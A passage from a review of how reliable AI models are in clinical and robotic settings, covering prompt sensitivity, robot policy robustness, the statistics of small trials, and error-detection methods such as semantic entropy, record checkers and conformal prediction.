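The model with the lowest rate of changes, 15%, gained little from its consistency, since it answered only 29% of the original questions in that set correctly, and guessing among five options would give 20%. Compression also made some models less stable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions whose answers switched between right and wrong rose from 12% to 20% on one set but did not change on the other.

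Larger models seem less sensitive to wording. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal models on classifying chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, using four equivalent prompts. It used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement across the prompts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one experiment, GPT-5 scored 0.75 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.76, while Janus-Pro, a smaller open model, scored 0.05. In another, which used somewhat different prompts and added old reports, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 0.95.

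If a model calls half of the X-rays abnormal, even a kappa of 0.75 means that two of the prompts produce different answers for about one X-ray in eight.

### When the answer ought to change

A model should give consistent advice only when the clinical content stays the same. If a patient's potassium falls from 4.0 to 2.5, repeating the earlier advice is a mistake. Unchanged advice should therefore count as a pass when a test only rewords the case, and as a failure when the test changes the clinical content.

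Restrepo and colleagues also replaced the X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis while keeping the original text. GPT-5's answers still matched the original diagnosis 82% of the time, compared with 83% before the change. When they kept the X-ray and replaced the text, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. Its answers therefore followed the text rather than the image, although the reading of an X-ray should depend on the image. The models had to answer "normal" or "abnormal", so they could not point out that the text and the image conflicted, as a radiologist might.

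Irrelevant text should not affect a model's accuracy, but when the researchers added five old reports on unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84%. The accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%. GPT-5 was much less affected by irrelevant text, but it still relied too heavily on text that appeared relevant.

### Consistency in the newest models

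Most of these clinical studies used models that developers have since replaced. The best evidence on the newest models comes from a general test, *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. They gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar questions, and each model answered every question six times.

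The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. If a model answers one question correctly in five of its six runs, 5 of the 15 ways to pick four runs avoid the error, so the chance for that question is one third. If it always answers the other three correctly, the family also scores one third, even though 23 of the 24 answers were correct.

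The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, got 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, got 91.2% and 63.0%. Refusals accounted for 4.4 points of Claude's shortfall.

Astra's results hardly varied between runs. Its chance of getting the same question right four times was 97.5%, almost the same as on a single try, so when it failed a question it nearly always failed it again. Its score fell mainly because a whole family of questions counts as failed if the model fails one of them. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed consistently, and the other half came from answers that varied between runs.

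These rates do not apply directly to hospitals. None of the questions is clinical, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The four questions in a family can also differ in their pictures or right answers, not just their wording, so a model cannot pass just by giving the same answer each time.

Extra reasoning raised the strict score, which for Gemini 4 Carbon went from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of radiology images, found instead that reasoning reduced agreement between runs. Two models answered each yes-or-no question three times at a temperature of 0.8. Switching on the reasoning mode lowered the consistency of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 8.8% and that of Seed1.5-VL by 0.84%. When a model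 writes more text before answering, random choices have more chances to change its conclusion.

The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues counted agreement even when the answers were wrong, whereas Kelly and colleagues counted only correct answers. The benefit of reasoning also depended on the task. High reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. Hospitals therefore have weaker grounds to expect that reasoning will make models read scans more reliably.

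People were not perfectly consistent on these questions either. Four people tried the first question in each of the 136 families, and all four were right on 86 of these questions. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for models. A model may therefore sometimes misread a photographed medication chart that a nurse can read at a glance.

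## Robot experiments in simulation and on hardware

Unlike a question to a language model, a robot trial can rarely be repeated exactly, because the first attempt may have moved an object. Researchers therefore usually measure a robot's reliability by counting successful rollouts, on hardware or in a simulator that can restore the starting scene. Hallucination is easiest to isolate before the robot moves, in planners where a language model first writes down the robot's goals.

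### Plans for objects that are not there

The *HEAL* study, the source of the dishwasher example, tested such planners. Chakraborty and colleagues took household tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and made the instruction and the scene disagree in four ways:

- They mentioned an absent object in the instruction, for example by warning the robot not to bump into a printer when there was none.
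- They removed an object that the task needed, such as the washing machine in a laundry task.
- They renamed objects in the scene, so that a bucket became a pail.
- They replaced all the objects with those of an unrelated scene.

They gave the resulting 2,574 prompts to 12 models. The table shows how often five of them included the absent object in their goals for VirtualHome or, for renamed objects, used the old name.

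| Model | Absent object mentioned | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Whole scene replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 81% | 47% | 28% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 31% | 27% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 46% | 37% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 51% | 8% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 8% | 7% | 20% |

The larger models mostly ignored an irrelevant object, but often invented one they needed to finish the task. Rates were much lower in BEHAVIOR, at 10% for GPT-4o and zero for Claude when the whole scene changed. BEHAVIOR's instructions name simple movements, such as putting a modem under a table, while VirtualHome's include tasks like writing an email, where the model must work out which objects to use.

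Some of these errors are more serious than others. Telling a robot not to touch a printer has no effect if there is no printer. A model that writes "bucket" for "pail" has identified the right object, although software that searches for the exact name may fail. The errors in the last column of the table are the most worrying, because the correct response there was to produce no plan.

Feedback helped more when it was specific. The researchers asked three smaller models to revise their goals after receiving either general advice or a message naming the objects they had invented. When the whole scene had changed, hallucination rates fell from 66%–71% to 55%–61% with general advice and to 25%–42% when the message named the objects. In a smaller test with multimodal models, giving them both a picture and a text description of the scene worked better than giving them either alone. Gemma 3 made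 plans that relied on absent objects 37% of the time with the picture, 33% with the text and 24% with both.

The study did not count a goal as a hallucination if it misused a real object, such as turning on the shower in place of a missing washing machine. It tested models from 2024 and early 2025. No robot carried out the goals, so the study does not show how often later stages would have caught the errors.

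### When the camera moves

VLAs usually learn from demonstrations that people recorded with fixed cameras. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on simulated tasks filmed by one fixed camera. It succeeded in 91.1% of rollouts with the camera in its usual place and 16.8% when the camera was moved. Success was lowest, at 1.1%, when the camera's distance changed. The objects, instruction and robot were the same in both tests.

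Many robots have a second camera on the wrist, which moves with the gripper. The researchers blocked that view to isolate the effect of the main camera, so a robot using both cameras would probably lose less performance.

Training with many camera positions raised the success rate with moved cameras to 79.8%. The researchers then showed the model two pictures of the same moment from different cameras during training, with the same starting noise, and penalised any difference between the movements it predicted. This raised the success rate to 87.2%.

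They repeated the comparison on a real robot that put a battery in a box, closed a laptop and took headphones off a stand. With ordinary training on several cameras, the robot succeeded in 80 of 90 rollouts from camera positions it had seen in training, but only 48 of 90 from new ones. Adding the penalty raised the result from new positions to 67 of 90. Even with the penalty, the robot removed the headphones in only 14 of 30 rollouts from new positions, often because the camera could not see the thin headband clearly.

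### Several changes at once

In a home or hospital, several conditions may change at once, such as the lighting and the position of the camera. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested six vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation with changes to the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of its movements and the wording of the instruction. They ran each model from 400 starting situations, first with each change alone and then with all six together, at three levels of severity.

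The policies had very different weaknesses. UniVLA succeeded in 93.9% of rollouts under normal conditions and 88.8% under the strongest lighting change, but only 3.8% under the strongest camera change. PredVLA, a far smaller model, fell from 79.3% to 1.2% when all six changes were applied together in their mildest form, largely because it failed when instructions were reworded.

A policy can also handle each change separately and still fail when the changes are combined. VLA-JEPA failed 13% of the mildest combined tests, and in three quarters of those failures it had passed all six separate tests. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT failed only the combined test in 13.5% of situations, and passed it despite failing a separate test in another 13.75%. Its overall success rate was therefore close to what the separate tests implied, although more than a quarter of the individual outcomes differed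 from what those tests implied. For VLA-JEPA at the same severity, 34.5% differed.

Chance could account for some of this. A policy that succeeds in 97% of rollouts whatever the conditions would pass all six separate tests in about 83% of situations (0.97⁶). Its combined result would differ from the separate ones in about 19% of situations by chance alone.

Sawada and Kasahara repeated their tests with new random seeds for the three policies that draw random noise, and the rates at which outcomes changed in each direction moved by less than three percentage points. These stable rates do not rule out chance, because changes due to chance would also occur at stable rates. Policies without a random draw, such as OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, provide stronger evidence that chance is not the cause, since up to 29% of their outcomes changed even at the mildest level.

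### The effect of noise alone

*Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a success rate varies when only the starting noise changes. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, used GR00T-N1.5, an NVIDIA model that generates movements from noise. They gave it one simulated task, moving an object from a cabinet to a counter, in five fixed scenes, and repeated the whole test ten times.

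The measured success rate of one version of the model ranged from 12% to 28% with 10 rollouts per scene (50 in all), and from 19.6% to 22.6% with 500 rollouts. The success rate of a better version, saved earlier in training, ranged from 37% to 39.6%. An improvement of two or three percentage points may therefore be noise, even after 500 rollouts of each model.

This is roughly what we would expect from counting statistics. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so ten times as many rollouts cut it to about a third. The real uncertainty is larger because a new test would also use new scenes.

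Choosing the best result to report biases the success rate upward. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and Yang and colleagues, like others, report the most successful one. Suppose 15 versions all have a true success rate of 70%, and the developer tests each in 75 independent rollouts. The highest of the 15 measured rates will be about 79% on average. Testing the chosen version again in new rollouts would remove this bias.

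### What 20 rollouts can show

Hardware tests are usually much smaller than simulated ones. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 rollouts, its measured success rate is 90%, but a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced this result, runs from about 70% to 97%. If the true rate were 70%, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or about 10 percentage points, so the measured rate would be about two standard errors above the true rate. If the true rate were 97%, the standard error would be about 4 points, and the measured rate would be about two standard errors below the true rate.

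This method gives the Wilson interval. For a measured rate p in n rollouts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

A competing robot with 15 successes in 20 trials would have an interval of about 53% to 89%. The two intervals overlap so much that the test could not show which robot is better.

A perfect score also leaves room for failure. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent rollouts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

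(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n.

Twenty rollouts without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15% (14% by the exact formula). Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 rollouts without a failure, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

These calculations account only for chance variation under the tested conditions. The robot with 80 successes in 90 rollouts from familiar camera positions has an interval of about 81% to 94%, but its success rate from new positions was 53%, far below that range. Similarly, if a robot always drops glass cups, 3,000 successful trials with plastic cups would not expose the problem. The calculations also assume that the rollouts are independent.

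### Timing a real arm

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on real-robot VLAs and found that most used 10 to 20 rollouts per condition and none gave confidence intervals. Arkhangelskiy's company, Positronic Robotics, runs a benchmark that records whether a robot succeeds and how long it takes.

In the benchmark, a robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy trained four VLAs on the same 449 demonstrations. Software chose which model ran next, and the operator did not know which one was running. For comparison, people controlled the same arm remotely.

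The basic measure is F(t), the share of items moved within t seconds. An item dropped outside the bins and lost counts as taking infinite time, so F(t) never reaches 100% for a robot that loses items. To calculate an average, Arkhangelskiy caps each time at 240 seconds.

| Controller | Average time per item | Chance of beating a person's time | Episodes with a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10.5 s | – | – |
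| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 2.7% | 18.6% |

The best models took about seven times as long as a person, partly because each lost item counts as 240 seconds. The ranking also depends on the measure. ACT had the best chance of beating a person because it was often quick when it succeeded, but its slow attempts and failures gave it only the third-best average.

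Arkhangelskiy then calculated how many rollouts different tests need. Estimating one success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 rollouts. Detecting a 5-point difference between two policies with a pass-or-fail test takes 600 to 1,500 rollouts per object for each policy. His alternative, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest vertical gap between two policies' time curves. It distinguished ACT from GR00T with 25 rollouts per object and from π0.5 with 30. He estimates that separating GR00T from π0.5 would take about 45.

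The comparison is useful, but the two tests do not measure quite the same thing. The pass-or-fail test checks for a difference in success rates, while the curve test can detect any difference in timing, even between two robots that fail equally often. The curve test also does not show which robot is better. A hospital mainly worried about failures would still need the larger number of rollouts.

A small change to the set-up could matter more than the choice of model. Moving the bins from one side of the camera to the other changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

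Success rates were also modest in another hardware experiment. Yang and colleagues tested three versions of GR00T-N1.5 on a humanoid robot that had to pick up a bottle, ball or box and put it back on the table. The versions succeeded in 22%, 26% and 28% of their 90 tests each, and the differences were not statistically significant.

### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

A general-purpose model can also control a robot without robot training. In November 2026, Wang, Dang and colleagues (*JustRUA*) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The model uses camera images to choose where each gripper should go. Ordinary planning software works out the path, the arm moves, and the model receives new images.

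The software around the model, known as the harness, made a large difference. With the benchmark's official harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 29.7 out of 100, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Wang and colleagues changed the harness in steps:

- They kept all the images from the attempt instead of only the latest ones, which raised the score to 34.7.
- They interrupted each movement after about 0.8 seconds so that the model could look again (38.0).
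- They added readings from the grippers, including the force at each fingertip (39.8).
- They added estimates of distance that another model made from the camera images (42.4).
- They let the model write code to calculate positions and removed a limit of 100 decisions per attempt (50.3).

Each version was tested once, and the estimated standard deviation of such scores is about 2.6 points. The smaller changes between versions could therefore be due to chance, but the total gain is far too large for that. So a low score for a robot controller may reflect its harness as much as its model.

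Results varied greatly between tasks. Even with the best harness, 21 of the 42 tasks scored below 50 in the first round. On a task that required swapping two T-shaped blocks, an earlier version scored 0 in four rounds and 100 in the other four. Each round used a different layout, which may explain part of the variation. But when the researchers set the model to reason less and repeated the same eight layouts, the result changed on four.

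Some failures fit the definition of hallucination for robots. In eight of the 21 low-scoring tasks, the model made a plan that did not suit the arm. For example, it tried to use one arm to flip a tile and set it in a row, which the arm could not do. When shown a successful example, the model passed the tile to the other arm, but it then knocked over the row and still scored 0. Other failures, such as a round doll slipping out of the gripper, were ordinary missed or weak grasps.

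### Failed tasks and unsafe movements

Success rates don't measure safety. A robot that hits a person's hand while delivering a cup may still be counted as successful, while one that stops halfway fails without hurting anyone. Only two of these six studies recorded events directly related to physical safety. One counted safety stops, and the other counted unwanted contacts.

| Study | What the researchers tested | What they measured besides success |
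|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Written goals | Absent objects and impossible states |
| Huang and colleagues | Simulated and real arms | No safety measure |
| Sawada and Kasahara | Simulated arms | No safety measure |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated robots and a real humanoid | Stage of the task reached |
| Arkhangelskiy | A real arm | Time, lost items and safety stops |
| Wang and colleagues | Two simulated arms | Dropped objects and unwanted contacts |

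None of them estimated the risk of injury. Wang and colleagues gave the model fingertip forces to help it detect whether the robot was holding something, but did not use the forces to judge whether a contact was dangerous.

Their counts suggest that completing more tasks does not necessarily make a robot's movements safer. Between the version that scored 38.0 and the one that scored 50.3, grasp attempts that left the gripper empty fell from 47 to 15 across 42 rollouts, but dropped objects rose from 26 to 34 and unwanted contacts between an arm and an object from 7 to 8. The counts cover the first 100 decisions of each rollout. Another AI model made them from video and included only clear cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

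The safety stops on the real arm are closer to a measure of danger, but they depend on the operator's judgement, and nobody knows what would have happened without them. They are also rare. ACT's 2.0% is 3 stops in 151 episodes (95% interval about 0.7% to 5.7%), and GR00T's 4.2% is 7 in 165 (about 2.1% to 8.5%). The data do not show that ACT is safer than GR00T, though SmolVLA clearly needed more stops than either.

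### What simulation leaves out

Simulation allowed Sawada and Kasahara to run more than 62,000 rollouts in their main comparison, which would be impractical on one physical arm. But 3,000 simulated rollouts without a failure would put an upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulator.

Simulators can leave out the effects of delays. In the GPT-6 tests, the simulation paused while the model ran its code. On a ward, a patient could reach across the table during that time, and the robot would then act on an old image. Arkhangelskiy lists delays, real-world vision and safety among the things that simulated benchmarks miss.

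Simulated tests can also rank designs differently from hardware tests. Yang and colleagues added features from a 3D-reconstruction model to GR00T-N1.5. In simulation, the modified model had a success rate of 69.7%, compared with 71.7% for the original. On a real humanoid, the modified model reached and touched the object in 84% of tests, compared with 58% for the original, although its overall success rate was not significantly higher. The tasks and robots differed between simulation and hardware, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to simulation alone, but a developer who relied on the simulated result might have discarded a useful change.

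Even the hardware tests used simpler settings than a home or hospital. The humanoid faced one object at a time on a table, and the arm with the bins worked at a fixed station under an operator's supervision. Neither test measured how the robot would behave if a person walked into its path.

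## Tests of methods that detect or contain bad outputs

Every model and robot tested so far makes errors, so hospitals and robotics groups need ways to catch bad outputs before anyone acts on them. They can compare several answers from the same model, check an answer against a trusted source, or make the model abstain when its confidence is too low. They can also use software outside the model, for example to block an order above the maximum dose. Any of these checks can miss a bad output or stop a good one, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

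### Comparing answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a question about which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. A model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. The simplest version of the method has three steps:

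- The model answers the question several times, usually ten, with random sampling switched on.
- A language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
- Software calculates the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

If ten answers split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats.

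Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten answers have an entropy of 2.30 nats if each has a different meaning, and zero if they all have the same meaning.

Researchers often score such methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while a version that measured differences in wording averaged 0.69. Semantic entropy's grouping step can cause false alarms. In one case it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, although the difference probably did not matter.

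A clinical note contains many statements, so two drafts may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split longer texts into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. They tested this on 150 claims from biographies, not on medical notes.

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) applied the simpler method to 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o answered each question 15 times, and the researchers discarded questions with entropy above 0.3. Their scale uses base-10 logarithms, on which the 7–2–1 split scores 0.35, so a question with that split would be discarded. Accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained.

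The figures imply that the filter withheld 262 of the 341 wrong answers (77%), but also 110 of the 365 right ones (30%). Much of the improvement in accuracy came from dropping hard questions. The filter kept 114 of the 125 questions about the type of scan, which GPT-4o was good at naming, but only 11 of the 125 about the abnormality, which it was poor at naming. GPT-4o got 4 of those 11 right. Randomly choosing the same number of questions of each type would still have raised accuracy to about 69%, so semantic entropy added about 7 percentage points beyond the effect of changing the mix of questions.

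Wienholt and colleagues put the cost at about $0.72 per question, mostly for comparing the answers in pairs. The process takes about six seconds if all the calls run in parallel, which is acceptable for a radiology question but far too long for a moving robot arm.

### Errors that repeat

A model that gives the same answer ten times has an entropy of zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not help with systematic errors.

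In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY tested four models on seven sets of general and financial questions, usually with ten answers to each question. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations had answers that were all grouped as having the same meaning. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy detected hallucinations with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, so on some sets it was no better than guessing.

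Part of this weakness may come from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used a numerical measure of similarity instead of checking whether each answer implied the other, so two summaries with different figures could count as the same. On the financial summaries, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.49, a method that used the degree of similarity without forming groups scored 0.75.

Token probabilities can help when a model's answers agree, because the model may repeat an answer while giving its tokens only moderate probabilities. A score based on these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81 with GPT-5.4. The score still misses errors that the model repeats with high confidence.

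*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats across samples remain as frequent, or become more frequent, as models grow. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that semantic entropy in that study had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for errors that did not. A larger model may therefore make fewer mistakes overall while a greater share of them escape this kind of check.

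### Majority voting

Majority voting uses the same samples to choose an answer instead of flagging a possible error. It helps when the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model picks the right drug in 40% of runs and the same wrong drug in the other 60%. The majority of nine runs is then right only 27% of the time, and the majority of 65 runs about 5%. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over four drugs, each would get about 15% of the votes, and the right drug would usually win.

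*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions. Althoubi reports that voting among sampled answers lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the spread of token probabilities could be used to select only the questions suitable for voting.

Althoubi tested how reasoning affects voting by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off. Each model answered every question eight times. On 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model were identical rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it. This chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons between the two modes. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. On the mathematics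 problems, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in either mode.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found that a unanimous vote among a model's repeated answers can be misleading, though doctors might take it as strong evidence. They had a small model answer medical examination questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions from the MedQA benchmark, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set of questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

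They then searched for documents that contradicted each unanimous answer and had the model answer again with those documents in view. Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of cases when the original was wrong and 3% to 6% when it was right. The check therefore provides some information about which answers are wrong, but the rates are too close together for a reliable alarm. With neutral instructions, the answer on MedQA changed in 12% of cases when the original was wrong and 3.6% when it was right. Because right answers were much more common, this produced about 12 genuine warnings and 23 false alarms. The standard version of the check took a median of 114 seconds per question, longer than producing the original answers.

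### Quotations that do not support the claim

Retrieval gives the model a source to work from, so it can expose an error that the model repeats every time. If the model must also quote the passage behind each claim, a program can check that the quotation is genuine, and a doctor can read it without opening the whole document.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models with 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. They gave each model sections from four American clinical guidelines and told it to attach an exact quotation to every claim. A program searched for each quotation in the cited section. Another language model then judged whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim. The table shows six of the models.

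| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Share of those claims that the quotations fully supported | All claims fully supported after a search for more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.8% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 44.1% | 38.6% |

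Among claims with genuine quotations, the share that the quotation did not fully support ranged from 21% to 66% across the 14 models. Most of these claims had partial support. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia. Its quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but did not mention 12 weeks. Other claims turned a weak recommendation into a strong one, or extended advice about one group of patients to everybody.

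The last column of the table suggests that most of the unsupported details were not invented. When the judge searched the sections Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85%. A doctor could not confirm the remaining 15% from the material provided, though they were not necessarily false. Most models did better when instructed to support every point of each claim, but this did not close the gap.

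The judge agreed closely with two human reviewers on a sample of 70 claims. But another model, GPT-4o mini, generated the questions from the content of the guidelines, so performance could be worse on questions that doctors ask. A quotation check also cannot detect that a guideline is out of date or that the answer left out an important warning.

### Comparing a summary with the patient's record

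To check whether a particular patient has a penicillin allergy, a checker needs the patient's record rather than guidelines. VeriFact, developed at Stanford by Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), breaks a summary into statements and searches the record for up to 50 facts relevant to each. A language model then labels each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's breathing tube. VeriFact found notes showing that the tube was for a procedure and labelled the statement "not supported".

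The test of VeriFact used 13,290 statements from summaries about 100 real intensive-care patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the reference was their majority label, with further review of disagreements. The table shows the results for AI-written summaries.

| Unit checked | VeriFact's agreement with the reference | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
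| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The VeriFact column measures agreement with the reference and the clinician column measures agreement between clinicians, so the two columns do not by themselves support the paper's suggestion that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician. Two clinicians who each match the reference on 92% of sentences, and err independently, will agree with each other only about 85% of the time. On that reasoning, a typical clinician matches the reference about as often as VeriFact does on sentences, and somewhat more often on single claims, at about 94%. The comparison favours clinicians because their own votes helped to set the reference, but it also favours VeriFact because its figures come from the best of many settings.

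Agreement was also high partly because many statements were easy to confirm. For single claims that at least one clinician marked "not supported", the clinicians agreed with one another only 34% of the time. Hospitals most need a reliable check for these disputed statements.

VeriFact cannot detect omissions, and it treats the record as true, so it will accept an error that a summary repeats from an earlier note. It also performs worse when the writer knows things the record does not contain. On summaries written by doctors, who had also spoken to patients and colleagues, it agreed with the reference on about 79% of statements, even when the researchers merged the two negative labels. A doctor who edits an AI draft to add something the patient just said could therefore trigger a false alarm.

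*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* reports a small test of false alarms at Duke University's health system. Scout searches patients' records and writes summaries with citations. Gao, Balu and colleagues ran a modified version of VeriFact on its output, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and then checked every claim by hand for five real patients.

The checker flagged 17 of 187 claims. Eleven flags were false alarms, so about two in three warnings would have wasted a doctor's time. Some false alarms occurred because the judge missed evidence that the tool had correctly cited. The other six flagged claims lacked support in the text given to the judge. Two of them were factually correct but inadequately cited, and the other four were errors, including findings that a more recent note had contradicted.

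The checker caught all six unsupported claims, but with so few claims, its true detection rate could be as low as about 60%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The five summaries were not typical, averaging 3.4 flags each compared with about 0.7 across all 70 summaries.

### A cut-off with a guarantee

Semantic entropy and record checkers produce scores or labels, but someone has to decide when the system should stop. Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a cut-off so that the error rate stays below a chosen target.

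Suppose a robotics group collects 99 situations in which people have marked the correct next action. For each situation, the group calculates a score:

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct action.

A high score means that the model gave the correct action little confidence. Now consider a new situation from the same source. Its score is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking of all 100 scores, so there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 known scores. For an error target of 10%, that score is the cut-off. With n past cases and an error target of ε, the position in the ranking is

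k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the robot keeps every action in which the model has at least 25% confidence. This list will contain the correct action in at least 90% of new situations. That holds even if the confidence figures are inaccurate, though the list will be longer.

KnowNo, a system presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), decides when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model suggests four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each choice a probability. If only one choice passes a cut-off, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person.

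In the researchers' example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both pass the 25% cut-off, so the robot asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave it 90%, the robot would act without asking.

A task with several steps needs a different score, because each action changes the situations that follow. KnowNo treats the whole task as one case and scores it by the model's lowest confidence across the correct steps. In experiments with simulated and real robots, it needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives while meeting the chosen success rate.

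The guarantee has several limits, even when nothing about the robot's surroundings changes:

- The 90% is an average over possible sets of past cases. With 99 cases, one set might give 86% and another 94%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off to be 99% sure of meeting their target.
- It is also an average over situations. A robot could succeed in 95% of common tasks and 45% of rare ones and still average 90% if one task in ten is rare.
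- The person must choose correctly when the robot asks.
- If the model is confident in a wrong action, that action may be the only one on the list, and the robot will carry it out without asking. The guarantee allows this as long as it is rare enough.

The guarantee also does not limit how often the robot asks for help, and later work has tried to make it ask less. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) include the cut-off in the model's training. If both the correct action and the strongest wrong action pass the cut-off, the training penalises the wrong one, so the robot has fewer cases with two plausible options. Their method needed less help than other training methods in simulated planning tasks, and they also tried it on hardware with tasks unlike those in training.

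### Guarantees for medical answers

Wang, Wang and Yang used a related method to decide when a medical system should answer. They tried a range of cut-offs and, for each one, counted the system's errors on the past questions it would have answered. They accepted a cut-off only if so few errors would have been very unlikely had the true error rate been above the target. For example, 15 errors in 200 answers would be strong evidence that the true rate is below 15%.

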